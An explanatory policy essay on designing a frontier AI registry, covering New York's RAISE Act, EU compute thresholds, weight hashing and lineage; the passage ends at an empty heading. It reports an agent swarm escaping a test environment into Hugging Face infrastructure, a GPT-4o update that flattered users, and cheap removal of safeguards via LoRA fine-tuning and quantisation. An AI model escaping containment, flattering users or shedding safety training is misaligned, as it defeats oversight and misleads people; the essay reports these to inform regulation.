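# What a frontier AI registry should list: weights, systems, deployments or developers

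## What a registry records, and the four things it could list

A registry is an official list of people, organisations or things, with the facts an authority holds about each. Governments keep registries of companies, cars, medical devices, pesticides and securities offerings. A registry of frontier AI would cover the most capable general-purpose AI of its day. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines registration as a formal requirement that a government agency know of a person, a company, a piece of property or a type of good before that person or thing can operate legally in the country.

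Older registries list different kinds of things. A car registry has one entry per vehicle, under its own identification number, while a company registry lists legal persons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) registers both the establishments that make or import medical devices and the devices they sell. An AI registry could have an entry for each file of trained weights, each complete AI system, each deployment of a system, or each company that develops AI systems. A registry's unit of registration is the kind of thing that gets its own entry.

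Registration differs from a licence, which an authority grants only to applicants who meet its conditions. The AI proposals require a developer to report facts, such as which tests it ran, but not to pass any test. This is because, according to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), safety evaluation for AI is still too immature for a regulator to enforce standards with confidence. In practice the difference is smaller than it sounds. Hadfield would penalise commercial buyers who fail to check a model's registration, and would let the authority suspend a registration if serious enough risks came to light. Registration would then be close to a licence that every applicant receives at the start.

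Registration does not have to mean publication, so how much the public may read is a separate choice from what the registry lists. Hadfield's aim is "legibility" to the state, meaning that officials learn what exists and who is responsible for it, much as a tax office sees a company's accounts without publishing them. Developers have trade secrets to protect, and McKernon and colleagues warn that the results of capability tests could help a malicious actor misuse a model. Many registries publish only some of the information they collect. The FDA, for example, publishes basic facts about approved drugs but keeps clinical trial data confidential.

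### From one request to the company behind it

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks an AI assistant about a policy. The assistant is a deployment, which is a system that a particular operator puts to use in a particular place for particular users. The insurer is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the system to use. If the users were instead staff of the company that built the assistant, it would be an internal deployment, whether or not the company also released the system to others.

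Her question goes first to the system, which is one or more models and the software, instructions, tools and filters they run with. The software adds standing instructions to the question and may fetch the policy from a database. This kind of software, called a scaffold, gives a model tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. The system also contains safeguards, which are filters, classifiers or access rules that limit what the system does or for whom.

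The text then reaches a model. A model has an architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, and weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The weights are stored in files and determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Training changes them continually, so engineers save them from time to time. A checkpoint is the weights as saved at one moment of training or after one update. The developer is the legal person that trains the model or has it trained. The developer may also be the deployer, for example when it runs its own chat service.

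The claims handler can see almost none of this. She knows the name on her screen, and the same name may stay there while the developer replaces the weights underneath. Connecting the screen to a file takes technical evidence:

- A hash is a short string computed from a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes, so it can serve as a fingerprint for weights.
- Lineage is the record of which earlier weights a model was made from, and how.
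- An attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software and files it is running.

A registry of "AI models" must distinguish models from systems, or it is unclear what it should list. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms in academic and official documents, but only 43 of an AI model. A 2024 memorandum from the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose AI definitions many laws follow, describes a model in five different ways, several of which conflict. The paper takes three tests from that memorandum. A component belongs to the model if the system needs it to draw inferences, if training changes it, and if it usually stays fixed after deployment. Weights meet all three tests. The claims handler's question does not, because it is data passing through the model, and neither do the intermediate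 values the model computes.

This distinction has mattered in real disputes. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application named AlienChat of producing obscene material, and found the fault in the components they had built around the underlying model. An entry for the weights alone would have led investigators to the wrong company. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the data may already have been embedded in the model, where disclosures could not remove it. A registry that listed only the service could have shown the matter as closed.

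### What sets off the duty, what gets the entry, who files

A car triggers the duty to register and is also the thing listed, and its owner files the entry. With AI, one thing can trigger the duty while another is listed, and the filer may not own either, so a registry's designer has to decide separately what triggers registration, what is listed and who files.

The trigger is the test that decides whether a duty to register applies. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares three legal measures. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The final version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, covered models trained with more than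 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, with lower figures for a model fine-tuned from one already covered. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate other models on grounds that include the number of users.

Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an inspector can check it afterwards. But it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly would have fallen outside SB 1047. Compute totals also depend on what developers have to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost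 and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers can hide substantial parts of their work if they are allowed to leave out discarded branches of training.

Even a perfect compute trigger would not settle what the registry should list. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to trigger regulation by a property of the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They also describe a hybrid, a statute that applies to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations and covers the company's risky activities as a whole, including some that have little to do with that model, such as detecting insider threats. A registry built on this plan would have one entry per company, even though the law applies because of a model the company trained. New York's RAISE Act likewise has developers register. Or a law could do the reverse, applying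 only to companies above the spending line and requiring each to list every weight file it holds.

The filer is the person who must submit an entry and keep it correct. It makes sense to give this job to whoever has the facts, but different parties have different facts. The developer knows how much compute went into training, while the insurer knows which of its staff use the assistant and for what. In the FDA's drug registry, manufacturers, repackers and relabelers all register, because each does something to the product that the others cannot vouch for. A registry of deployments that took filings only from developers would depend on developers knowing what their customers do.

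### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

The US debate over a frontier registry starts from a short commentary, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023). It proposed that developers of models near or slightly above the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 disclose to the government each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The disclosures would be confidential, and in the United States they would go to a secure office in a department such as Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The weights and the training data themselves would stay with the developer. The commentary sets no filing date, but it would make deploying or using an unregistered model unlawful, so a developer would have to file before deployment.

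The commentary's unit is "the model", which it treats as something everyone can recognise, such as the next iteration of GPT-4. It doesn't say whether an updated checkpoint or a compressed copy counts as a new model.

Hadfield's 2026 restatement keeps the same unit of registration and specifies what developers would report: training compute, the quantity and sources of data, the number of parameters (another word for weights), the tests they had run, and what they knew of the model's capabilities and risks. She explains that the threshold marks the point beyond which the state lacks visibility, and is not an estimate of where danger begins. She leaves open whether a business that downloads a model and runs it only for its own processes should have to check the model's registration.

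She also proposes a separate registry for AI agents, which are systems that take general instructions, make a plan and act on it with tools. If an agent signs a contract or infringes a patent, the injured party needs to find a human or a company to sue, and an entry for the underlying model would not identify the user who launched the agent. Her choice of unit therefore depends on what the registry is for.

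McKernon and colleagues, with Hadfield among them, worked the idea up into a full design in 2024. A model would qualify if it met any one of several conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens (fragments of text or other data) of training data;
- at least 10^12 parameters active while it runs;
- at least 10^23 operations, if its training data or demonstrated abilities concern a high-risk area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

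The developer would file with a national government before giving the public access, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Only approved officials could see the registry, except that anyone could look up whether a given developer had registered a given model. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of it during testing, but they judged that earlier filing would burden developers and yield less reliable information. Under this rule, a developer that deployed a system only internally would never have to register it.

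The proposal would register each model version, and developers could group similar versions into a family. The required fields include the developer's legal name and emergency contacts, the hardware, the security standards, evaluation results, intended uses, and how the developer monitors the model after deployment. An entry for a model would therefore also hold facts about the company and about the system in use. Those facts could go out of date while the weights stayed the same, for example if the developer weakened a safeguard or opened a new sales channel.

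### One developer, 120 deployments

The number of entries for a single developer can vary widely depending on what a registry lists. For example, a hypothetical developer releases four checkpoints of its model in one year and saves each in three numerical formats, because storing the weights with fewer digits makes the model smaller and cheaper to run, though it may reduce its quality. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 weight files, each with its own hash. The developer runs every file under two safeguard settings, a strict one for the general public and a looser one for vetted customers, which makes 12 × 2 = 24 systems. It offers each system through five channels, including its own app and a cloud company's marketplace, which makes 24 × 5 = 120 deployments.

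| Unit of registration | Entries for the year | What would add an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | another company crossing the trigger |
| Weights | 12 | a new checkpoint or a new format |
| System | 24 | a different safeguard setting |
| Deployment | 120 | a new channel |

A single training run above 10^26 operations could trigger the duty in every row. The figure of 120 is on the low side because it counts each channel once and leaves out internal deployments. If every business that bought access through a channel counted as a separate deployer, the number of entries would rise with the developer's sales.

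### What the entries are for

A longer list is worth compiling only if someone can use its entries, and there are three uses by which to judge whether a registry should list weights, systems, deployments or developers.

An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims about its AI. The auditor has to know that what she tested is what people use. Hadfield notes that this is hard to establish from outside, because an evaluator who tests a proprietary model over the internet can seldom tell whether the developer has modified it since, or which model a particular prompt reached.

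Incident attribution means tracing a harmful output back to the deployment, system and weights that produced it, and to whoever was responsible for each. McKernon and colleagues suggest linking the registry to a mandatory incident database so that officials can match each incident to a registered model, but that match would not be specific enough for a case like AlienChat.

Finally, enforcement requires a legal person to hold accountable and a specific thing to correct or stop. Company registration already provides the legal person, since a registered company names an agent to accept legal papers on its behalf. But it does not help an official work out which of 120 deployments to switch off.

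## Registering the developer

New York has chosen to list developers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a "large frontier developer" must register with the state. This is a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one that it intends to take past that figure. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that meets only the compute condition does not have to register, but it must publish some basic facts about its models and report serious incidents.

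The revenue condition is recent. Under the first version of the Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a company was a large developer if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment she signed in March 2026 replaced the spending condition with one based on revenue. The thresholds now match California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. A regulator can check revenue fairly easily because companies already calculate it for their accounts, but it is a poor guide to how capable a company's models are.

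### What a New York entry contains

A developer registers by filing a disclosure statement. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces the section that sets out what the statement must identify:

- the developer, and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office it has in New York;
- its owners. A privately held company lists everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, and everyone who did at any time in the previous five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only holders of 50 per cent or more;
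- a point of contact for official inquiries, with a second and a third in reserve.

For a public company with many shareholders, the list of owners will usually be blank.

The section does not require the developer to name any models. The hypothetical developer with four checkpoints and 120 deployments would have one entry, which would not show how many models it had released or where people were using them.

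The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the reported information changes materially or if ownership of "the frontier model" passes to someone else. The last condition is odd because the statement does not identify a model. A statement renewed because a model was sold could therefore omit both the model and its buyer. A fifth checkpoint or a looser safeguard would not require a renewal.

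New York collects facts about models through other filings. A developer must publish a report on its website when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. A large developer must also send the state, normally every quarter, a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. An official compiling a list of a company's models would have to start from the company's website, which would have no reports on unreleased models.

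The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the registry. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). According to National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, the developer sets up access, confirms that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submits the required information. The guide does not itemise the form, so it does not show whether DIGIT asks for more than the statute lists.

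On a plain reading of the statute, DIGIT could ask for a list of models, or even a hash for each weight file, without going back to the legislature. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and section 1429 lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements. As the law stands, though, New York is building a directory of companies. The public will be able to see the names of those that have filed, but not their contact details, and the companies will share the cost of running the scheme.

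The New York rule has one clear advantage over the 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues, in which a developer files only before giving the public access. Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement. A company that trains a model in New York and deploys it only internally must therefore still register.

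### The case for listing companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for this approach. They wrote about regulation in general rather than registries, but much of their case is about the difficulty of saying which models a law covers, and a registry of models has the same difficulty.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of o1-mini, the small model that outperformed larger ones, reflects a change in how developers improve their models. OpenAI trained the o1 models to reason at length before answering, and the same weights give better answers when given more computing time. A count of training operations leaves that computing out. The small models also improved quickly, with o3-mini matching the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. The evidence that these models fall below 10^26 operations is indirect, since OpenAI has not disclosed their training compute. For o1-mini,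 Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft paper that put it at about 100 billion parameters, though they accept this figure could be wrong.

Even with full access to a developer's records, an inspector would have to decide what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several cases in which the answer is unclear:

- A developer uses one model to write the training data for another. Does the computing that produced the data count?
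- A training run fails, and engineers restart it from an earlier checkpoint. Does the repeated work count?
- A model goes on learning after deployment. Does all the computing used to run it become training compute?
- A model above the threshold helps to discover a more efficient architecture, and the developer uses it to train a new model that stays below the threshold. Should the law cover the new model because of where its design came from?

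A legislature could answer all of these questions, but another state might answer them differently, and the same model would then be covered in one state and not in the other. New York's definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification in the computing total, but does not mention synthetic data or failed runs. National Law Review advises developers to write down their "computing assumptions", which suggests that each company will make the first count itself.

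These objections weaken the case for a registry of models much more than the case for New York's. A company has to register there if any one of its models passes 10^26 operations, so it doesn't matter if its smaller models fall short. Disputes about the count will mostly concern companies whose largest model is close to the threshold. If each model needed its own entry, the same dispute could arise over every small model a large company released.

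One alternative is to base the trigger directly on dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject this for now because a developer that looked for dangerous properties in its models and found them would bring regulation on itself, so developers would have a reason not to look. Researchers also disagree about how to measure such properties, which may first appear partway through training, when they are hardest to assess.

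Their next objection is that models can work in combination. A developer can run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task, and there is no good reason to assume that this is safer than running one large model. They also imagine a company with two models: a highly capable autonomous agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker model with some. Either might be fairly safe alone. Registering the company would at least direct an official to the developer that holds both. It would help less if a customer combined models from two developers, because neither developer's entry would mention the combination.

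Other risks come from how a developer operates rather than from the properties of a model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that the company had guarded badly, or managers might quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such lapses. A developer might use a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways the developer did not intend, to train its successors or to watch for security breaches. All of this can happen before a product exists. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 a swarm of autonomous agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A registry of commercial products would not have covered that test.

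Finally, any duty that applies to each new model requires a definition of "new". Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and re-scaffold existing models. A strict definition would require a filing for every minor adjustment, while a loose one could miss an important change. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or deploying. It would also report separately any decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whatever it calls the result. This avoids having to define "new", but leaves the company to decide where one model ends and the next begins. It also wouldn't help an auditor find out whether the checkpoint she tested is still in use.

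A company would meet their $1 billion trigger if it spent that much on research aimed at broadly capable general-purpose models in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US companies are working at the frontier, and they expect this group to change more slowly than its models do. Legislators could also count only computing costs, or combine the spending test with a compute threshold.

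AI developers have been compared with banks, which US law regulates largely as companies because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory because of something the manufacturer does. The bank comparison fits well for a developer that runs its models on its own servers and can change them at any time. A developer that publishes its weights is more like a drug maker, because the copies people have downloaded stay the same whatever happens to the company.

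### When the company is hard to identify

A developer registry is only as reliable as its rules for identifying the developer, and those rules work poorly in several ordinary situations.

Suppose a company with $50 million in revenue trains a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. If training took more than 10^26 operations, New York's RAISE Act would require a basic public report and notice of serious incidents, but the company would not appear in the registry. If training took less, the Act would not apply to it. A small company could build such a model below that threshold by distillation, which means using a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The first version of the Act counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the final definitions omit that clause. Even the first version would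 not have covered this company, because it applied only to companies that had spent $100 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede most of this point. They suggest that if dangerous capabilities spread to a manageable number of smaller companies, a separate set of rules could cover those companies. If the capabilities spread further, governments might consider strict limits on possessing and using powerful models, which would seriously restrict personal liberty. They also recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the remaining risk from models behind the frontier.

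The RAISE Act's definition of a "person" includes joint ventures, so a venture that trains a frontier model can itself be a developer. Whether it has to register depends on whose revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. The Act adds the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the venture, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, but it does not define control. A parent that owns 80 per cent would almost certainly count. If two parents each own half and neither can outvote the other, their lawyers could argue that neither has control, which would leave a venture with no sales of its own below the threshold. DIGIT might reply that the definition of a person also includes any "group of persons acting in concert", and treat the venture and its parents as one developer.

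If a company splits itself up to stay below a threshold, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, US courts and regulators already have ways to treat the parts as one company. They can "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners, apply the integrated enterprise test from labour law, or use the tests of common control from banking regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that evasion should be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. Their argument is convincing when the second company is a shell. But a genuine joint venture is not an evasion, and these doctrines do not settle which partner should file the entry or keep it correct. New York's ownership rules are also unclear for joint ventures. A venture is usually privately held, which suggests the 5 per cent rule, but if its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the 50 per cent rule applies and a partner with 40 per cent could go unlisted.

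A spin-off can go unregistered without anyone intending it. A large developer might move a research team and some unreleased weights into a new company, then give the shares to the developer's many shareholders. If nobody controls both companies, they are not affiliates. The new company holds a frontier model that it did not train, and it had no revenue last year, so New York would not require it to register. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger works better here because it includes planned spending, so a new company that expected to spend $1 billion this year would be covered at once. New York does require private companies to list large former owners, including those of a predecessor, which would help an official trace a spin-off back to its parent, but only once the spin-off has to file. A simpler rule would transfer the duty to register to the new company along with the weights.

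This gap is wider when a developer sells weights outright. If the hypothetical developer sells one of its four checkpoints, in all three formats, to a trading company that will run it privately, the developer must renew its disclosure statement. The buyer has trained nothing, so it is not a frontier developer and can run the model without registering. Its status is less clear if it fine-tunes the model, because the Act counts the original training run towards the model's total compute but also seems to require that the developer itself used that much. National Law Review recommends "closer assessment" for companies that modify models in this way. The Act's penalty clause is also confusing, because it refers to "any person" who operates "a large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not discuss sales, and their spending test would cover the buyer only if it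 was itself a very large AI developer. When a car is sold, its registry entry stays and the owner's name changes, but a registry that lists only developers has no entry for the model to update.

A foreign developer that publishes its weights may never appear in the registry. The RAISE Act covers frontier models that operate even partly in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters, so the state could claim jurisdiction once a New York business ran a downloaded copy. But the developer has to register only if it develops, deploys or operates the model in New York itself. The state would probably have to argue that putting the weights on a foreign server for anyone to copy counts as deploying the model in New York. The revenue test would cover a laboratory owned by a large foreign conglomerate but not an independent start-up with equally capable weights. A government laboratory might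 not be covered at all, since the definition of a person appears to be limited to nongovernmental bodies.

If the foreign developer ignores the law, nobody else has to file in its place, because the businesses running the copies are deployers. The weights would still be in use in New York but would not appear on the list of developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer no solution to this. They doubt that even strict controls on possessing and using models would work without close cooperation between governments.

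### The proposed RAISE Act 2.0

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a successor bill at the end of October 2026. It would cover any company that develops frontier models and has spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. StateScoop reports that the change aims to include well-funded companies that have not yet released a product, which the revenue test can miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is similar but sets the line at $1 billion in a single year, so the bill would cover some developers that theirs would not. A developer that spent $400 million a year, for example, would qualify under the bill in its third year but would never reach their line. However, as reported, the bill counts money already spent, so a new company with very large plans would have some time before the law applied to it.

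The bill would also give the state much more information about each developer. Developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, including whether they were using models to speed up the development of later ones. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research. A senior officer would have to certify the company's filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, and outside auditors would examine its safety practices every year. StateScoop adds that the auditors would need a state licence, and that DIGIT could limit a developer's computing for training and automated research if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

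Automated research, for example, belongs in a company's entry. It concerns how the whole organisation works, often with several unreleased models at once, so it would not fit naturally in any single model's entry. The quarterly reports alone would not identify which weights the company was using or selling.

Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the lack of federal policy had increased the pressure on states to act. The Trump administration has promoted a single federal law over a patchwork of state ones. Under the existing RAISE Act, DIGIT may designate a federal law on incident reporting that is at least as strict as New York's, and a developer that complies with it then also satisfies the state's requirement. The Act has no such provision for the disclosure statement, so a developer listed in a federal registry would still have to file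 with New York unless Congress overrode state registration.

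## Registering the weights

Unlike New York's list of companies, a registry of weights would have an entry for each model. The entry would identify one set of trained weights by its hash and stay with those weights when they change owner or are sold under another name.

A product name can't identify a specific set of weights. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The release finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had trained the model further, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also reported five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Users saw the name GPT-4o throughout, so a registry of names would have shown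 a single unchanged model.

### What goes into an entry

The developer first decides which files the entry covers. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 200 gigabytes, usually split into dozens of files. The weights come with a configuration file, which describes the architecture, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into fragments and gives each fragment a number. The entry should cover these too, because the same weights produce nonsense with the wrong tokenizer. It should leave out standing instructions and filters, which belong to the system.

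The developer then runs each file through a hash function. A common one, SHA-256, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The developer lists the name, size and hash of every file in a fixed order, and hashes the list. A change to any file therefore changes the final hash. In practice, each of the hypothetical developer's 12 weight files would be a set of files like this, with one final hash. The weights never leave the developer, and nobody can reconstruct them from the hash.

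The regulator has to specify this procedure exactly. If one engineer splits the weights into 40 files and another splits them into 60, the final hashes will differ even though the weights are the same. One remedy is to ignore the file boundaries and hash each table of numbers inside the model separately, in a set order.

Lineage needs its own fields:

- the hash of each set of weights the new one came from (its parents);
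- what the developer did to them, such as further training, conversion to another format or merging;
- who did it, and when;
- the compute used for that step, and the running total;
- the data used, if there was further training.

Suppose the hypothetical developer trained each checkpoint from the one before and converted each one into two other formats. Of its 12 entries, one would have no parent, three would have a parent by further training, and eight would have a parent by conversion. An official could quickly see that all 12 belonged to one model's history.

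Distillation is harder to record because the new model may contain none of the weights of its teacher, the model it learned from. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure excluded the cost of training R1, the more powerful model that V3 learned from. To record where a model's abilities came from, a registry should require the teacher's hash as well.

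Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, but files with different hashes may still be nearly the same. A thief could change one unimportant bit of a stolen model so that it no longer matched its registry entry. An investigator would then have to compare the weights themselves, which requires access to the original. A correct hash in the registry also doesn't prove that the developer's servers are running that file.

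### Formats and compression

Some conversions change the hash without changing the weights. Every number in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has an exact equivalent in the standard 32-bit format, so converting a model from bfloat16 to 32-bit doubles the size of the files and gives them new hashes but keeps every number the same. The model's answers may still differ occasionally, because hardware rounds intermediate results differently in the two formats.

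Quantisation, which compresses the weights to fewer bits, changes their values. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, but four bits can represent only 16. The software typically divides the weights into small groups, chooses a scale for each group and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. At four bits, the 200-gigabyte model shrinks to a little over 50 gigabytes. Developers readily quantise models because the smaller version often scores almost as well on standard tests.

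Those scores can hide a large change. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested language models that had learned particular news articles and books and were then trained further to forget them. The researchers measured how much of the material the models still knew, then compressed the models to four bits and measured again. When the forgetting method was designed to protect a model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the material before compression and 83 per cent after it.

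Rounding explains this. A method designed to preserve other abilities changes each weight only slightly. Suppose the available values are 0.1 apart and the extra training moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.29. Both round to 0.3, so compression undoes the change. An eight-bit format has finer steps and would keep more of the change.

The experiment concerned articles and books, so it does not show that a model would also recover knowledge of biological weapons, for example. But a developer that removed such knowledge, tested the 16-bit files and released the 4-bit ones would be relying on a test of different weights. This is a good reason to give each format its own entry, with a field for the format the developer tested.

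### Adapters and merged models

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without changing the original files. The best-known kind comes from *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables. If a table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can change all 100 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two thin tables and adds their product to the original. If the thin tables are 10,000 by 8 and 8 by 10,000, they hold 160,000 numbers in total. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes.

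A registry that hashed only the large files would miss a change made with an adapter, because the operator loads the registered model with its hash unchanged and adds the unregistered adapter to it. An adapter therefore needs its own hash and a field naming the model it fits. If the operator permanently adds the adapter's numbers to the original weights, the new files have a new hash but behave the same as the original model with the adapter.

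It may also be unclear who should file. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model remotely, with the customer supplying the data and the developer keeping the resulting weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding which of them has modified the model. A registry could sensibly consider the same factor when deciding who files, since a customer who never has the weights file can't compute its hash.

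Merged models have more than one parent. In the simplest kind of merge, an engineer averages the corresponding weights of two models with the same architecture, which requires almost no computing. The European Commission tells developers to include the compute that went into all the combined weights in the merged model's total, but it does not explain what to do if the parents share an ancestor. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7×10^24 operations, fine-tunes two copies with 10^24 operations each, and merges them. Counting the base once gives 9×10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, while counting it twice gives 1.6×10^25, which is above it. Counting once is surely right, because the developer trained the base only once, but an official needs the lineage fields to see that the two parents have the same base.

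### When changed weights need a new entry

Regulators and researchers have used or proposed several tests for when a change matters. These tests give very different results for the hypothetical developer's four checkpoints in three formats.

| Test for a new entry | Entries for the year |
|---|---|
| Any changed bit | 12 |
| EU notification | 1, if all four checkpoints come from one large pre-training run |
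| Developer's own test of "substantially modified" | anywhere from 1 to 12 |
| Most capable members of a family | 1 full entry and 11 names, if no later checkpoint is much more capable |

Requiring a new entry for any changed bit leaves no doubt about when one is due, and software could file the entries automatically. But a developer may save hundreds of checkpoints that it never uses, so the rule needs a starting point, such as when the developer first deploys a checkpoint, internally or otherwise. The rule also treats a harmless change of format the same as months of further training, so an official can't tell from the number of entries whether anything important has happened.

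#### The EU's broad idea of a model

Under EU rules, developers must notify the European Commission of their most capable general-purpose models but need not list weight files, so the rules depend on what counts as one model. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, the long initial training that gives it its general abilities. Anything the same developer later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. The Commission chose this broad reading because distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

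According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate their computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large run starts. The notification may therefore arrive before there are finished weights to hash. It must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, with an allowed error of up to 30 per cent, and explain how the developer calculated it. The developer may add arguments that the model, despite its size, does not pose systemic risk. It submits all this through EU SEND, a secure platform.

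Later changes appear in the technical documentation, which the developer must keep up to date and hand over on request. An official who read only the notification would not know whether the model had changed since.

#### The one-third rule

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a developer if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 3×10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the new one is too, and the modifying company must send its own notification. Its documentation need only cover the modification.

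The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the rule never applies to the original developer. If a developer doubled the compute behind its own model, the Commission would still count it as one model. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but it bases its enforcement on them, and its website still offered the July 2025 text in August 2026.

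The Commission uses a share of the original compute instead of a fixed amount because a fixed threshold would catch small changes to large models and miss large changes to small ones. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training data, so training a larger model on the same extra data takes proportionally more compute. If an outsider retrains all the parameters, P stays the same, so using a third of the original compute means using about a third as much data as the original training did.

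If an outsider doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3×10^24 operations. In the example above, an outsider who knows that the original took 3×10^25 operations may use up to 10^25 before the rule applies, while one who doesn't know may use only a third of that. A registry with a compute field open to outsiders would remove this difference.

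The bigger weakness is that a dangerous change can be very cheap. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports undoing the safety training of a Meta model for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. Meta trained the model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 8.4×10^23 operations, a third of which is 2.8×10^23. At the speed the Commission assumes for a common AI chip, one processor running for 1,000 hours would perform about 5×10^20 operations, about 500 times too few.

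The one-third figure is only an indication, and the European Commission could still argue that removing a model's safety training significantly changes its systemic risk. But most companies will probably consider only the number. The Commission's *General FAQ* encourages this by presenting the high threshold as a way to spare most fine-tuners the duties of a developer. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the test.

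#### Leaving the decision to the developer

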